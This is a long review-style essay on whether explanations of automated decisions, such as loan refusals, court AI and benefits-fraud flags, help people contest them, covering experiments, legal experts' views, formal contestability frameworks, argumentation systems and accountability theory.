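The researchers attribute the rise in trust to people's sense that the procedure was fair. Feeling respected was the strongest factor and accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the relationship between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says that an explanation signals that the court respects people's need to understand. But participants rated both respect and trust themselves, so the two ratings may partly reflect the same good impression of the court.

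### A sexist loan refusal

The Dublin participants imagined losing, but the release does not mention any comparison between right and wrong rulings. John-Mathews (2021), in *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability*, made such a comparison with loans. In June 2020, 800 members of a consumer panel imagined that a bank's algorithm had refused them €1,500. Half of them got a sexist refusal, based on the details of a real woman in a German credit dataset whom the model refused but would have accepted as a man. The other half got the same details, but their model did not use gender.

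Each half was divided into four groups of 100. One group got no explanation, one saw a points system with all its values, one saw Shapley values, and one got counterfactuals about the loan's size and duration. John-Mathews then recorded who criticised the decision in a comment and who wanted to contest it.

| Explanation | Criticised a sexist refusal | Criticised a non-sexist refusal | Wanted to contest a sexist refusal | Wanted to contest a non-sexist refusal |
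| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55% | not reported | 58% | not reported |
| Points system | 51% | 35% | 55% | 39% |
| Shapley values | 55% | 44% | 66% | 43% |
| Counterfactuals | 38% | 39% | 37% | 20% |

When refusals came with counterfactual explanations, people criticised a sexist refusal no more often than a non-sexist one. The advice was the same in both cases and didn't mention gender, because nobody can be expected to change gender to get a loan. It was also bad advice, since participants learned that the bank would have approved them if they had asked for €3,000 to €4,000, at least twice as much as they wanted. Even so, criticism of the sexist refusal fell from 55 percent without an explanation to 38 percent with counterfactuals. If the counterfactuals had no effect, a gap that large would arise less than 2 percent of the time.

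The share who wanted to contest the decision fell from 58 to 37 percent, but this result is less certain. John-Mathews reports a p-value of 0.1, which is oddly high for a gap of 21 points between groups of 100. Fairness ratings hardly differed between the groups, so people can be less willing to contest a decision without thinking it fairer.

John-Mathews concludes that a bank that tested all these explanations on users and kept the one that drew the least criticism would choose the counterfactuals, which were the worst at exposing the sexism. This would happen without anyone at the bank intending to hide it.

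Switching to a more revealing explanation would help people with a higher education more than those without. Among people with a higher education who saw the points system or Shapley values, 78 percent wanted to contest the sexist refusal and 47 percent the non-sexist one. For people without a higher education, the figures were 36 and 32 percent. This group more often made general criticisms, for instance that a bank's decisions should be more humane, and less often criticized how the algorithm had treated them.

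### What legal experts found lacking

Laypeople might miss problems that a lawyer would find. State and colleagues contacted about thirty experts on European data protection law, of whom nine completed a questionnaire and six gave interviews. The experts played the role of legal adviser to a bank whose model had refused a customer a loan. Each saw a SHAP explanation of the model as a whole and two of three explanations of the individual refusal: SHAP values, counterfactuals from the tool DiCE, and rules from the tool LORE. LORE shows one rule that led to the refusal and another that would have led to approval.

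The experts found most of these hard to understand. The explanation of the whole model did worst, because it contained nothing about the customer. One expert could not see how anyone would build a coherent argument from it. SHAP values for the individual refusal drew mixed opinions. They might show a customer where to ask further questions, but most experts thought them inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. Opinions on LORE ranged from "hardly helpful" to "fairly intelligible".

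One expert called the counterfactual explanation "great to make a customer happy" because it told the customer how to improve, but found it no help in assessing discrimination. This fits what John-Mathews observed. Another expert pointed out that counterfactuals let a customer check whether the bank had entered her data correctly, but only for the entries the explanation mentions.

Some experts also felt that the explanations lacked a justification. The tools showed how the model had treated the customer's data but not why the bank was entitled to treat it that way, much as MYCIN could display a rule without the reason for it. One interviewee thought most of the explanations lacked the arguments a person would want to make.

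State and colleagues included one customer whom the model had rightly classified as high-risk and one whom it had wrongly refused. The experts' answers hardly differed between the two. One expert said it made no difference whether the model was right, because people need to know how it works in both cases. This is sensible, since a customer can't tell in advance which case is hers. But the study doesn't show whether any of the explanations would help a wrongly refused customer recognise the mistake. With nine experts, it is better suited to identifying problems than to measuring how common they are.

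### What people say they want

People want explanations when a bank refuses them credit. For *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK*, Lui, Lamb and Durodola (2025) surveyed 62 members of the public and 37 people from the banking sector. Of the public, 98.4 percent thought customers were entitled to an explanation for a refused loan, and 65.6 percent thought it very important that this be a legal right. Even among the banking respondents, 86.5 percent supported a mandatory right to an explanation after an automated refusal, and 51.3 percent would put that right above the protection of trade secrets.

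When asked what an explanation should contain, 83.3 percent of the public chose a full list of the criteria and 81.7 percent chose the bank's concerns about the application. Only 43.3 percent wanted to know what role AI had played. Most would be content with an email, about half wanted a person to call them, and 6.8 percent wanted a chatbot to explain.

The survey recruited the public through email and social media and did not select people whom a bank had refused. It is therefore weak evidence about refused applicants, who might want more detail, or might want the loan and care little about the reasons. Almost all respondents agreed that customers deserve an explanation, and that result probably isn't an accident of the sample. But the statement is easy to agree with, and agreement doesn't show that an explanation would help customers.

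Lui and colleagues cite a 2003 review by Shaw and colleagues, who found that people accept a poor outcome more readily when the decision-maker explains it, because they consider the process fair. Lui and colleagues treat this as a reason for a right to explanation. They also want explanations to help applicants challenge biased or inaccurate decisions. An explanation that made applicants accept inaccurate decisions would work against that aim.

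### Two readings of a fall in appeals

A fall in appeals can be good. Many refusals are correct, and someone who learns that theirs was is better off not spending time, and sometimes money, on an appeal. The decision-maker then has more time for people with a real grievance. But it could also mean that people are giving up valid complaints.

The total number of appeals does not show which of these possibilities occurred. In an invented example, 100 people are refused, 20 of them wrongly. Without an explanation, 60 people appeal, and with one, 45 do. Each row below is a possible result.

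| Situation | Appeals against the 20 wrong refusals | Appeals against the 80 correct refusals | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| The explanation helps people recognise correct refusals | 12 | 33 | 45 |
| The explanation discourages everyone equally | 9 | 36 | 45 |
| The explanation hides mistakes | 4 | 41 | 45 |

What matters is the gap between two rates:

gap = share of wrong refusals appealed − share of correct refusals appealed.

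In this example, 60 percent of each group appeal without an explanation, so the gap between their appeal rates is zero. An explanation raises the gap to about 19 percentage points if it helps people tell the cases apart, leaves it at zero if it discourages everyone equally, and lowers it to about −31 points if it hides mistakes.

The Dublin averages fit any of the last three rows. If a court's AI really is reliable, people who learn this from a description of it may be right to appeal less, even if they learn nothing about their own case. But the same description would presumably also reassure people about an unreliable AI.

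In John-Mathews's figures, counterfactuals appear to discourage valid complaints about as much as other complaints. Compared with the points system, they lowered the share of people who wanted to contest a sexist refusal by 18 percentage points and a non-sexist one by 19. The groups are small, and a full comparison isn't possible because the figures for people who got no explanation are missing.

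A decisive experiment would need participants with something to lose. For example, researchers could pay people to complete a task and let software decide who gets a bonus. They would deliberately corrupt some records, so that they knew which refusals were wrong, and randomly give people no explanation, an empty one or a specific one. Participants would pay a small fee to appeal, and those who succeeded would get the fee back and receive the bonus. The researchers could then test whether specific explanations widened the gap between how often people appealed wrong refusals and how often they appealed correct ones. Afterwards, they would pay everyone who had wrongly missed out.

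Nobody appears to have run this experiment in full. John-Mathews came closest, but the loans were imaginary and participants could only say whether they wished to contest the decision. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) included wrong AI suggestions, but its participants were using AI advice to make a choice, not facing a decision about themselves. When the AI was wrong, text explanations led people without AI experience to abandon their own answer 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for people with experience. Experiments on conversational explainers have found similar over-reliance. It is therefore plausible that explanations can lead affected people to drop valid complaints, but someone who has just been denied a loan has more reason to be suspicious than someone doing a quiz.

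There is even less evidence from real decisions. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) reviewed research on AI in the UK justice system and found no study of the effects on people whose own case had gone through an AI-assisted process. People who actually lose may be angrier than people who imagine losing, and therefore harder to placate. They may also be exhausted or short of money, and glad of a reason to stop contesting the decision.

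### Sedative or sign of respect

In *A Procedural Sedative*, Metikoš (2025) argues that the European right to an explanation risks placating people instead of helping them contest decisions. A recent ruling by the EU's highest court excludes information too technical for a layperson, including the formula, from the explanation people are owed. The decision-maker therefore produces and selects the explanation, although it has an interest in avoiding blame. Metikoš observes that the right to an explanation does not guarantee an accurate one, and outsiders can hardly check its accuracy without the technical details.

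This argument is about incentives and does not establish that organisations use explanations in this way. The experiments make the danger credible, since a general description of an AI system reduced the intention to appeal and useless advice about a loan reduced criticism. Metikoš would keep the right but strengthen it by requiring models that people can read, giving outside critics as much access as possible and making sure people can actually contest a decision.

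The best argument for giving explanations that change nothing is that people are owed reasons. The philosopher Alexis Morin-Martel discusses relational theories of procedural justice, which hold that fair treatment matters to how an institution relates to a person, not only to the accuracy of its decisions. He notes that defenders of dignity such as Jeremy Waldron also see intrinsic value in judicial procedures. On such views, a lender that gives reasons treats the applicant as someone who can understand and answer them. An applicant who was correctly refused and has no prospect of a better score would still have a legitimate complaint if the lender ignored her request for reasons.

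Metikoš accepts that people value transparency and participation even when these do not affect the result. But he calls this a "double-edged sword", a phrase he takes from the legal scholar Robert MacCoun, because people who care about considerate treatment are easier to manipulate by offering it. A caring explanation may do more harm than good if the people who receive it have no real way to resist the decision.

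The argument from respect justifies giving people honest reasons, but not every explanation that makes them feel respected. One test is whether a person would still feel respected if she knew how the organisation had chosen what to tell her. An applicant who is correctly refused and given her true score and the cut-off has little to resent. The loan applicant might be grateful for a courteous letter about her debt, but not after finding out that the lender had left out the late payment because it would have prompted questions.

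## Challenging a decision

Someone who is willing to appeal still needs grounds. If the loan applicant says only that the refusal was wrong, the lender will want a reason to believe her, since every refused applicant can say the same.

Contestability is a person's ability to show that a decision already made is wrong and have it reversed. Huang and Grote define it as having enough information to have a basis for demanding that the decision-maker revoke the decision, or at least review, correct or rerun it. Information meets their "triggering" standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, so that the decision-maker has to look again, and their "overturn" standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. They adopt the triggering standard, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would satisfy the overturn standard.

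Challenging a decision differs from recourse, which accepts the decision, and from justification, which concerns the rule as a whole. Developers and decision-makers have to justify the rule, but Huang and Grote leave it to the affected person to find the error in a single decision. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) puts the burden of proof on the organisation instead. For a loan decision, a sensible compromise would be for the applicant to point out a possible error and the lender, which holds the records, to show that there is none.

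Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, find two kinds of reason for letting people contest decisions. Challenges correct errors, and hearing a challenge shows respect for the person who brings it. The quality of the applicant's evidence matters mainly for correcting errors.

### Wrong by whose standard

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the decision-maker's own aims. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and a school wants to fail students who cheated. For a loan, let y be 1 if the person would repay and 0 if not. There are then three decisions to compare, each of them 1 for approval and 0 for refusal:

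- The normatively correct decision is d* = y.
- The epistemically correct decision is d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise.
- The actual decision is d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise.

Here x is the person's true record and x̃ is the record on file. The true probability that someone with record x repays is p(x), and p̂ is the model's estimate of it. The cut-off τ reflects how much risk the bank accepts.

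Bad luck can make an epistemically correct decision normatively wrong. For example, a bank may approve a borrower with an excellent record who then loses her job and defaults. The bank accepted some mistakes of this kind when it chose the approval threshold τ. The actual decision can also be wrong because the estimate of the borrower's risk is inaccurate or her file contains false information.

The loan applicant's file is wrong. If the lender's formula is right about people with her true record, the epistemically correct decision was to approve her. Nobody will find out whether approving her was also normatively correct, because she never got a loan to repay.

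"Normative" is used narrowly here and excludes disputes about the bank's rules themselves. For example, the framework does not help an applicant who thinks it unfair to penalise late payments only when a borrower's debt exceeds a certain amount. Freiesleben and colleagues leave such disputes aside because they expect most challenges to end in negotiation, where it helps to hold the bank to principles it already accepts.

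They rank the grounds for a challenge in four levels, from strongest to weakest:

| Level | Meaning | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges whether this person would repay | Facts the model did not consider |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is not the one her true record warrants | Wrong data, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about some similar record | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
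| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for some similar record | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition |

They prove that each of the lower three levels implies the one below it, provided that the file is correct. The loan applicant's file is incorrect, so the refusal of her loan is epistemically contestable even if the formula is perfect for every possible record. She could therefore search the model for errors in cases near hers and find none.

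### Why a strange explanation is weak evidence

Explanations are supposed to help people challenge decisions by letting them compare the model with what they know. If a lender's explanation implies that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances, she will suspect that the model is faulty. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that, if her intuition is sound, she can infer that the model errs for someone like her, but not necessarily in her own case.

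Challenging a decision with a counterfactual relies on the intuition that very similar people should get the same decision, or d(x) = d(x′). A counterfactual is a similar record that the model treats differently, so d̂(x) ≠ d̂(x′). One of the model's two decisions must therefore be wrong, but it may be the other person's. Suppose that x, a number between 0 and 1, is a person's true chance of repaying, and that the bank should approve anyone above 0.5. Its faulty model approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.20 learns that someone at 0.26 would have got the loan. She has found a real mistake, but the bank should have refused both of them.

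Using German credit data, Freiesleben and colleagues built a decision tree that they deliberately allowed to grow too complex. It refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 marks but would have approved a request for 1,382. The model was right 68 percent of the time, slightly worse than approving everyone, so the example doesn't show how often real lenders' models behave this way.

With LIME, the intuition is that a certain input can only help. Suppose p never falls as input k rises, but LIME gives that input a negative weight wₖ. The model must then be inaccurate somewhere nearby if

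E[(g(z) − p̂(z))²] < Var(wₖzₖ),

where g is LIME's simple model and z runs over altered records whose inputs vary independently. A curve that never falls cannot follow a falling line. The closest it can come is to stay flat, and a flat line misses by exactly the variance on the right. If LIME fits the model better than that, the model's estimate must fall where the true probability doesn't.

Even then, every nearby decision may be right. In the one-number example, suppose the faulty model's estimate falls from 1.0 to 0.6 as x rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The true chance of repaying rises over that range, so the estimates are badly wrong. But the estimated and true chances are both above the cut-off for everyone in that range, so the bank is right to approve them.

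An anchor can conflict with a rule that someone considers a sufficient reason for a decision. Suppose everyone who meets condition A should get a loan, but anchor B predicts refusal with precision 1 − δ. If P(A ∩ B) > δ, more people covered by the anchor deserve approval than receive it, so the model must wrongly refuse some who deserve it.

This last result is less damaging to explanations than it looks. In Freiesleben and colleagues' counterexample, the person doesn't meet condition A. If she did, and the rule were sound, the decision to refuse her would be wrong, and she could say so without any anchor. But hardly any rule about credit is that reliable. Even a very high salary may not make up for heavy debts. An explanation describes the model, and she also needs to know what the right decision would have been.

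A strange explanation may still meet Huang and Grote's lower standard. For example, a lender that learns its model rewards people for asking for more money has good reason to reconsider the case.

### Wrong data

A false entry in a person's record gives her the clearest ground for having a decision reversed. Her argument needs three premises: the model decides correctly on correct records (d̂ = d), she can prove that her record is x and not x̃, and the correction changes the output (d̂(x) ≠ d̂(x̃)). Then d(x) = d̂(x) ≠ d̂(x̃), so the decision she received is not the one her true record warrants. Removing the false late payment raises the loan applicant's score from 38 to 58, so the lender should approve her.

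The first premise is strictly false, because no real model decides correctly on every record. But Freiesleben and colleagues point out that a bank can hardly deny it without questioning the model it relies on. If the bank accepts a score of 58 from everybody else, it needs a specific reason to reject hers.

The second premise is harder for her to rebut, because it is difficult to prove that she did not miss a payment. The creditor that reported the late payment has the relevant records. The lender could ask the creditor which address and date of birth are on them, which would probably settle the question in a day. If the lender instead requires her to disprove the late payment from her own papers, she may never be able to.

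Some corrections also leave the decision unchanged. If the applicant's income were 20 instead of 30, she would score 28 with the false entry and 48 without it, and the lender would refuse her either way. She would still want the entry removed, because she would then be 2 points short of a loan instead of 22.

### Disagreement among equally good models

Predictive multiplicity is disagreement about one person among models that perform equally well overall. Developers make many choices when they train a model, and some are arbitrary, such as the random numbers that start the process. Other choices could have produced a different model that was just as accurate. Suppose that the lender could equally well have used

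score = 40 + income − debt − 5 for each late payment.

Under a different model, the loan applicant would have scored 53 and got the loan, even with the false entry on her file. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that if the bank has no reason to think its own model is better, it has no better reason to refuse her than to approve her.

They turn this into a lower bound on the probability of error:

P(d̂(x) ≠ d(x)) ≥ min{P(d̂(x) = 1), P(d̂(x) = 0)}.

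The probabilities refer to a model drawn at random from those the same development process could have produced. If 4 of 10 such models approve the applicant, the estimated bound is min(0.4, 0.6) = 0.4. Four of the models are wrong if she should be refused, and six are wrong if she should be approved, so at least 40 percent are wrong about her in either case.

The theorem's lower bound of 40 percent on the chance of error applies to a model drawn before anyone knows what it will decide. The lender's model has already refused her, so it is one of the six that did, and those six are either all right or all wrong. We can't tell from the theorem which is more likely, so we can't conclude that her refusal has at least a 40 percent chance of being wrong.

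The bound can also hide a strong argument. If nine of the ten models would approve her and the lender happens to use the tenth, she has an excellent argument, but the bound falls to 0.1, the same as if only one of the ten approved her. It would be more useful to tell her how many models would have approved her. Ten models are also too few for a good estimate, since 4 approvals out of 10 are compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent.

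The theorem assumes that the file is correct. If we remove the false late payment, both formulas give the applicant the same score, 58. An appeal based on multiplicity could therefore win her the loan for the wrong reason and leave the false entry in her file for the next lender to find.

The result also depends on who builds the set of models. A bank that varies only the random numbers used in training will probably find little disagreement, while a critic who tries enough different methods can find a model that approves almost any borderline applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues would draw the set at random from plausible, high-performing models, without looking at the applicant's record. They also require that all the models come from the same selection process, which rules out some of the ways a critic could pick a favorable model. But the bank designs that process and the applicant can't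 check it, so an auditor would have to.

The bank also has a stronger objection. It has to set a cut-off somewhere, and only refused applicants will appeal. If it reverses a refusal whenever a fair number of its models would have approved the applicant, it will lend to people whom most of the models classify as too risky, which in effect lowers the cut-off. It could instead combine the ten models and follow the majority, which would refuse the loan applicant by six to four.

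I would not expect a bank to treat disagreement as sufficient for reversal, then, though it is a good reason for a closer look.

The reason is strongest when the models' estimates are far apart, because the bank then knows little about this person and could ask her for more information. When all the estimates lie close to the cut-off, more information may not help, but the bank loses little by approving her.

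### Facts the model never considered

A school's software flags a student's essay as the work of a chatbot. She brings her professor handwritten notes, earlier drafts and the document's version history. The software may have been right to find the text suspicious, but the professor now knows more than the software did. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence. In symbols, new facts e overrule a decision based on record x if

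d_X(x) ≠ d_{X,E}(x, e),

where the first decision is correct given the original inputs X and the second is correct given X and the additional facts E.

They appeal to the principle of total evidence, which holds that people should base their beliefs on everything they know. They also offer a theorem that if the probabilities are exactly right, using both X and E will on average lead to no more normatively wrong decisions than using X alone.

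As a claim about the number of errors, the theorem holds in general only when the cut-off is 50 percent. Suppose a bank requires an 80 percent chance of repayment, and 200 applicants each have an 85 percent chance. It approves them all, and 30 default. New facts then divide them into 100 people with a 95 percent chance and 100 with a 75 percent chance. The bank now refuses the second group, 75 of whom would have repaid, and 5 people in the first group default, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 30 to 80. The bank is still better off, because a cut-off of 80 percent makes sense only if a default costs it four times as much as turning away a good borrower. If turning away a good borrower costs one unit, its losses fall from 120 units to 95. Weighting the errors repairs the theorem, but more evidence can still hurt many of the people it concerns.

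The theorem also assumes that the decision-maker sees the new facts about everyone, but in an appeal, people choose what to submit. A student whose version history shows one large paste will not submit that history, and a determined cheat can also ask a chatbot to write drafts. The professor has to judge how easily someone could have faked the evidence.

No model can do this for her, because nobody has data on how often students with such drafts turn out to be honest. Freiesleben and colleagues concede that decision-makers rarely know how an arbitrary new fact changes the probability. When they don't, the affected person has to explain why the fact matters, and the two sides negotiate. Freiesleben and colleagues think decision-makers should be most open to such evidence when the model is inaccurate or uncertain about the person.

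Seeing people's data, running alternative models and reading their submissions all cost money, and the first two may expose trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a right to contest means little without this information, and that a decision-maker who can't provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. However, they assume that both sides want the correct result. They leave open who should supply the evidence and mediate if they don't.

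### Repeated questions and a case worker

Huang and Grote assume that the two sides are opponents. They ask whether counterfactual explanations would help three people with different grounds for complaint.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder and failed employers' personality tests when he applied for low-skilled service jobs. Knowing that a better test result would have got him an interview would help him challenge the decision, and without that fact he would hardly have a case. But he would also have to show that his illness explained the result and had little bearing on the work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point. Another candidate might receive the same counterfactual and have no such reports.

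Sometimes a counterfactual is enough by itself to challenge a decision, for example if a candidate learns that he would have got an interview if he were white. Huang and Grote argue that he may rely on this even if a smaller change, such as another year's experience, would also have got him the interview. Finding such counterfactuals can take many tests, because a model might reject a candidate if only her race is changed to white or only her sex to male, but accept her if both are changed. With n characteristics that each have one alternative value, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of changes to check, or 31 for five characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

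Discrediting the apparent reason for a decision does not show that the decision was mistaken. In an invented case, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not have done so if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, and people with this blood disorder tend to have too much iron. If the model is right 95 percent of the time, he can argue that his case is among the 5 percent it gets wrong. He needs to know a good deal of medicine to argue this, and the prediction could still be correct, because thalassaemia itself often causes anaemia and tiredness.

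Aisha's bank has the wrong figures for her debts. If the bank tells her that it would have approved a debt-to-income ratio below a certain level, she can work out that hers is already lower. But the counterfactual may just as well be about a different factor. Huang and Grote advise the bank to skip the counterfactual and ask her to confirm its record. Asking the loan applicant to do the same would have uncovered her late payment before the lender refused her.

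For problems that checking the file won't catch, they propose letting people test several counterfactuals of their own choosing. This would stop the decision-maker from selecting only harmless ones, and it would let people use what only they know. Behm could test the personality score and then his race, without wasting a query on whether a doctorate would have helped.

But people may not know which questions to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with unexplained headaches who knows his own habits but not which of them matter, and needs a doctor to ask the right questions. They suggest that a case worker with legal, statistical and subject knowledge could do the same for affected people, and could learn from earlier complaints where a model tends to fail. Huang and Grote don't settle who would employ the case worker. One employed by the lender would have a conflict of interest,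 because helping an applicant succeed would work against the employer.

Huang and Grote acknowledge several drawbacks to this arrangement. Lenders ration queries because repeated ones risk leaks and gaming, but any limit makes a useful discovery less likely. Privileged people are also usually best placed to game a model. Case workers cost money, and the arrangement may demand more openness from automated decisions than anyone demands from human ones. Huang and Grote do not say how far these drawbacks are worth accepting. Asking people to check their files has smaller drawbacks, so it makes sense to start there and keep case workers for decisions with serious consequences.

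### Systems built to take objections

Most automated systems give people no way to object to a decision. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi et al., 2024) lists four things that a contestable system needs: explanations, grounds for the challenge, interaction between the two sides, and a way to correct any problems the challenge exposes. In the paper's example, a lender requires continuous employment and treats any career break as an interruption. An applicant can dispute the refusal, or how the rule was applied to her, because her break was parental leave. A regulator can dispute the rule for everyone. A feature attribution would show the applicant only that career breaks counted against her, which would give her less to argue with than knowing the rule.

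Leofante and colleagues favour computational argumentation, in which software represents a decision as a network of arguments that support or attack one another. Each argument has a base score between 0 and 1, and its final strength depends on the arguments connected to it. One common formula is

strength = b − b(a − s) if a > s, and b + (1 − b)(s − a) otherwise,

where b is the argument's base score, a the combined strength of its attackers and s that of its supporters. Several attackers with strengths v₁, v₂ and so on combine to 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…, and supporters combine in the same way.

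Suppose the lender used such a system and approved loans with a strength above 0.5. The claim "approve the loan" starts at 0.5. The applicant's income supports it with 0.6, and the late payment attacks it with 0.8. She then objects that the late payment belongs to someone else, and her objection gets a score of 0.9.

| Argument | Before the objection | After the objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her income covers her debt (for) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
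| She paid late (against) | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Approve the loan | 0.40 | 0.76 |

Here the explanation is the calculation itself, so it is faithful, and the objection changes the result. But that result depends on the objection's score of 0.9, which reflects how much the lender believes her, not whether she is telling the truth. If the lender scores the objection at 0.2, the late payment keeps a strength of 0.64, the claim reaches only 0.48, and the refusal stands.

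Existing systems differ in who may change the scores and weights. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a program in which a language model produces the arguments and users can adjust the scores or add their own arguments. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for calculating how to adjust the weights of the connections between arguments until a chosen claim reaches a desired strength. This suits film recommendations, one of the paper's examples, because the user is the authority on her own taste. But if an applicant adjusted the weights until the system approved her, the result would not show that she should have been approved.

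A successful objection may need to affect other people's cases too. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) build general networks from policy documents and reuse them for each case, so that a correction carries over to similar cases. They tested this on treatment recommendations for an aggressive brain tumour, using 360 constructed patient descriptions. The best version agreed with rules reviewed by an oncologist 88.2 percent of the time, about as often as a language model used directly (87.8 percent), but the worst agreed only 44.3 percent of the time. For a loan, the objection about parental leave ought to carry over, while the one about the mistaken late payment concerns a single file. Somebody has to decide which objections carry over and make sure that one applicant's correction doesn't harm others.

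Systems that weigh arguments may also favor people who make more of them. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), language models acted as advocates and judges in legal disputes. With 15 of the 20 judge models, the side that made more arguments won more often. This may partly reflect the advocates' skill, since one of the four advocate models typically made many more arguments than the others. The formula above has a similar tendency, because four weak arguments, each with a strength of 0.3, combine to a strength of 0.76. An applicant could therefore use a chatbot to strengthen a challenge by generating many weak arguments.

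In *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) consider argumentation the best basis for explanations in law, where new facts can overturn a conclusion that seemed sound. They acknowledge that researchers have yet to validate it in courts.

### What experts think a challenge requires

In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation from European universities and public institutions. The experts discussed a model that France's family benefits agency uses to look for fraud. The model covers 13 million households and selects about 100,000 a year for detailed investigation. Each expert advised both the agency and a fictional woman whom the model had flagged.

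Most of the experts treated explanation as a precondition for a challenge, but they meant two different things by it. A descriptive explanation covers how the system works, while a normative one gives the reasons for the decision and for using the system at all, and names the people responsible. One expert observed that a description doesn't establish that a decision is "correct, accurate, and legit". The experts were much more familiar with ways of explaining decisions than with ways of contesting them outside court, such as mediation or an ombudsperson.

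A usable complaints channel has several parts. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* summarises a procedure by Lyons and colleagues in which the person receives the decision, an explanation and a notice that she can contest it, and then has a way to start a review. The organisation must settle beforehand what people can contest, who may do so, who is accountable and what kind of review follows. Of these, the loan applicant's chatbot gave her only an explanation.

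Some of the experts Schmude and colleagues interviewed worried that a good channel for complaints would attract too many. One predicted that an agency with such a channel would be "submerged by requests and contestation". Another thought people had a duty of good faith not to contest acceptable decisions just to cause delay. An agency can avoid some complaints by letting people check their data before it decides, but if it still receives thousands of well-founded ones, the problem is with its decisions.

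Several experts doubted that individual complaints would help the woman much. One said that she "doesn't stand a chance", because the choice of risk indicators was biased against people like her and she could do little about them. If the agency has followed its own rules, she may have no error to point to. These experts had more hope for collective challenges to a pattern of decisions or the policy behind it, brought through class actions or civil society organisations.

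A company that assigned a stranger's late payment to the loan applicant because they share a name has probably made the same mistake with other people. Her complaint would correct only her own file, but a consumer organisation that collected such complaints could challenge how the company matches names.

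## Explanation as part of accountability

The lender can ignore the loan applicant's evidence, however good it is, unless someone can make the lender respond. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, an audit office, a superior or even a journalist. Bovens prefers this specific meaning and complains that "accountability" has become a vague word for good government.

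Bovens breaks this definition into seven elements. If the lender sent the applicant a letter with its formula, the cut-off and the full calculation of her score, the explanation would be perfectly faithful but would supply only part of the third element.

| Element | What the letter provides |
| --- | --- |
| 1. An actor and a forum | An actor, but nobody whose role is to examine what it did |
| 2. An obligation | None, since the lender chose to write and could stop doing so |
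| 3. Explanation and justification | An exact explanation, with no reasons for the rule |
| 4. The actor's own conduct | The formula, but not why the lender adopted it or whether anyone checked the file |
| 5. Questions | None, since the lender doesn't read replies |
| 6. Judgement | None that the lender has to hear |
| 7. Possible consequences | None |

The letter is still valuable because it tells her about the late payment. Bovens regards transparency as an important precondition for accountability, but transparency doesn't guarantee that any particular forum will look at what the actor has disclosed.

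Bovens argues that a relationship is accountable only if the actor can face consequences, because that possibility separates being held to account from "non-committal provision of information". Other scholars would call it accountable even if the forum could only ask questions and pass judgement. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" so as to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but often secure redress. The consequences may also come from someone other than the forum, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. The applicant can question the lender but cannot penalise it, so she needs the backing of an ombudsman, a regulator or a court.

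Accountability in this sense also concerns decisions already made. A lender that consults consumer groups before introducing a formula may well get a better formula, but it has not yet accounted to anyone for a decision. Bovens was writing about public authorities in the European Union. His definition also fits private lenders, though they usually answer to fewer forums.

### Explaining a decision and justifying it

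An explanation of the refusal describes how the formula produced a score of 38, while a justification gives reasons that refusing the loan was right under the rules that apply. Another borrower's payment might really have arrived late, but only because his bank's computers had failed. The lender's explanation of his score would be true and complete, so he could not dispute it. If the lender added that it penalises late payments because they suggest that a heavily indebted person is struggling, the borrower could reply that this reason doesn't apply to him.

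Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that credit law should require justifications. He relies on a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, meaning how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, meaning the reasons that support it. A judge, for example, has to set out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, but nobody expects her to report the mental process that led to her ruling. Górski thinks that explanation tools often give borrowers something closer to a description of the system's internal process than to a justification.

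Górski's analogy also covers lenders that buy scores from a credit bureau. A judge may consult an expert but can't justify a ruling just by reporting that the expert has decided the matter, and Górski would hold a bank to the same standard. He reads the European consumer credit directive this way because it requires an explanation of an assessment's significance and effects as well as its logic. Borrowers also need arguments to contest a decision. He calls technical explanations on their own a "regulatory fiction", because an organisation can formally comply without helping anyone.

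Górski's empirical evidence is less direct than his legal argument. He cites studies in which lawyers did not know how to interpret the output of explanation tools, but the tools in the one study he describes highlighted passages of text. A borrower may find a short list of points easier to follow.

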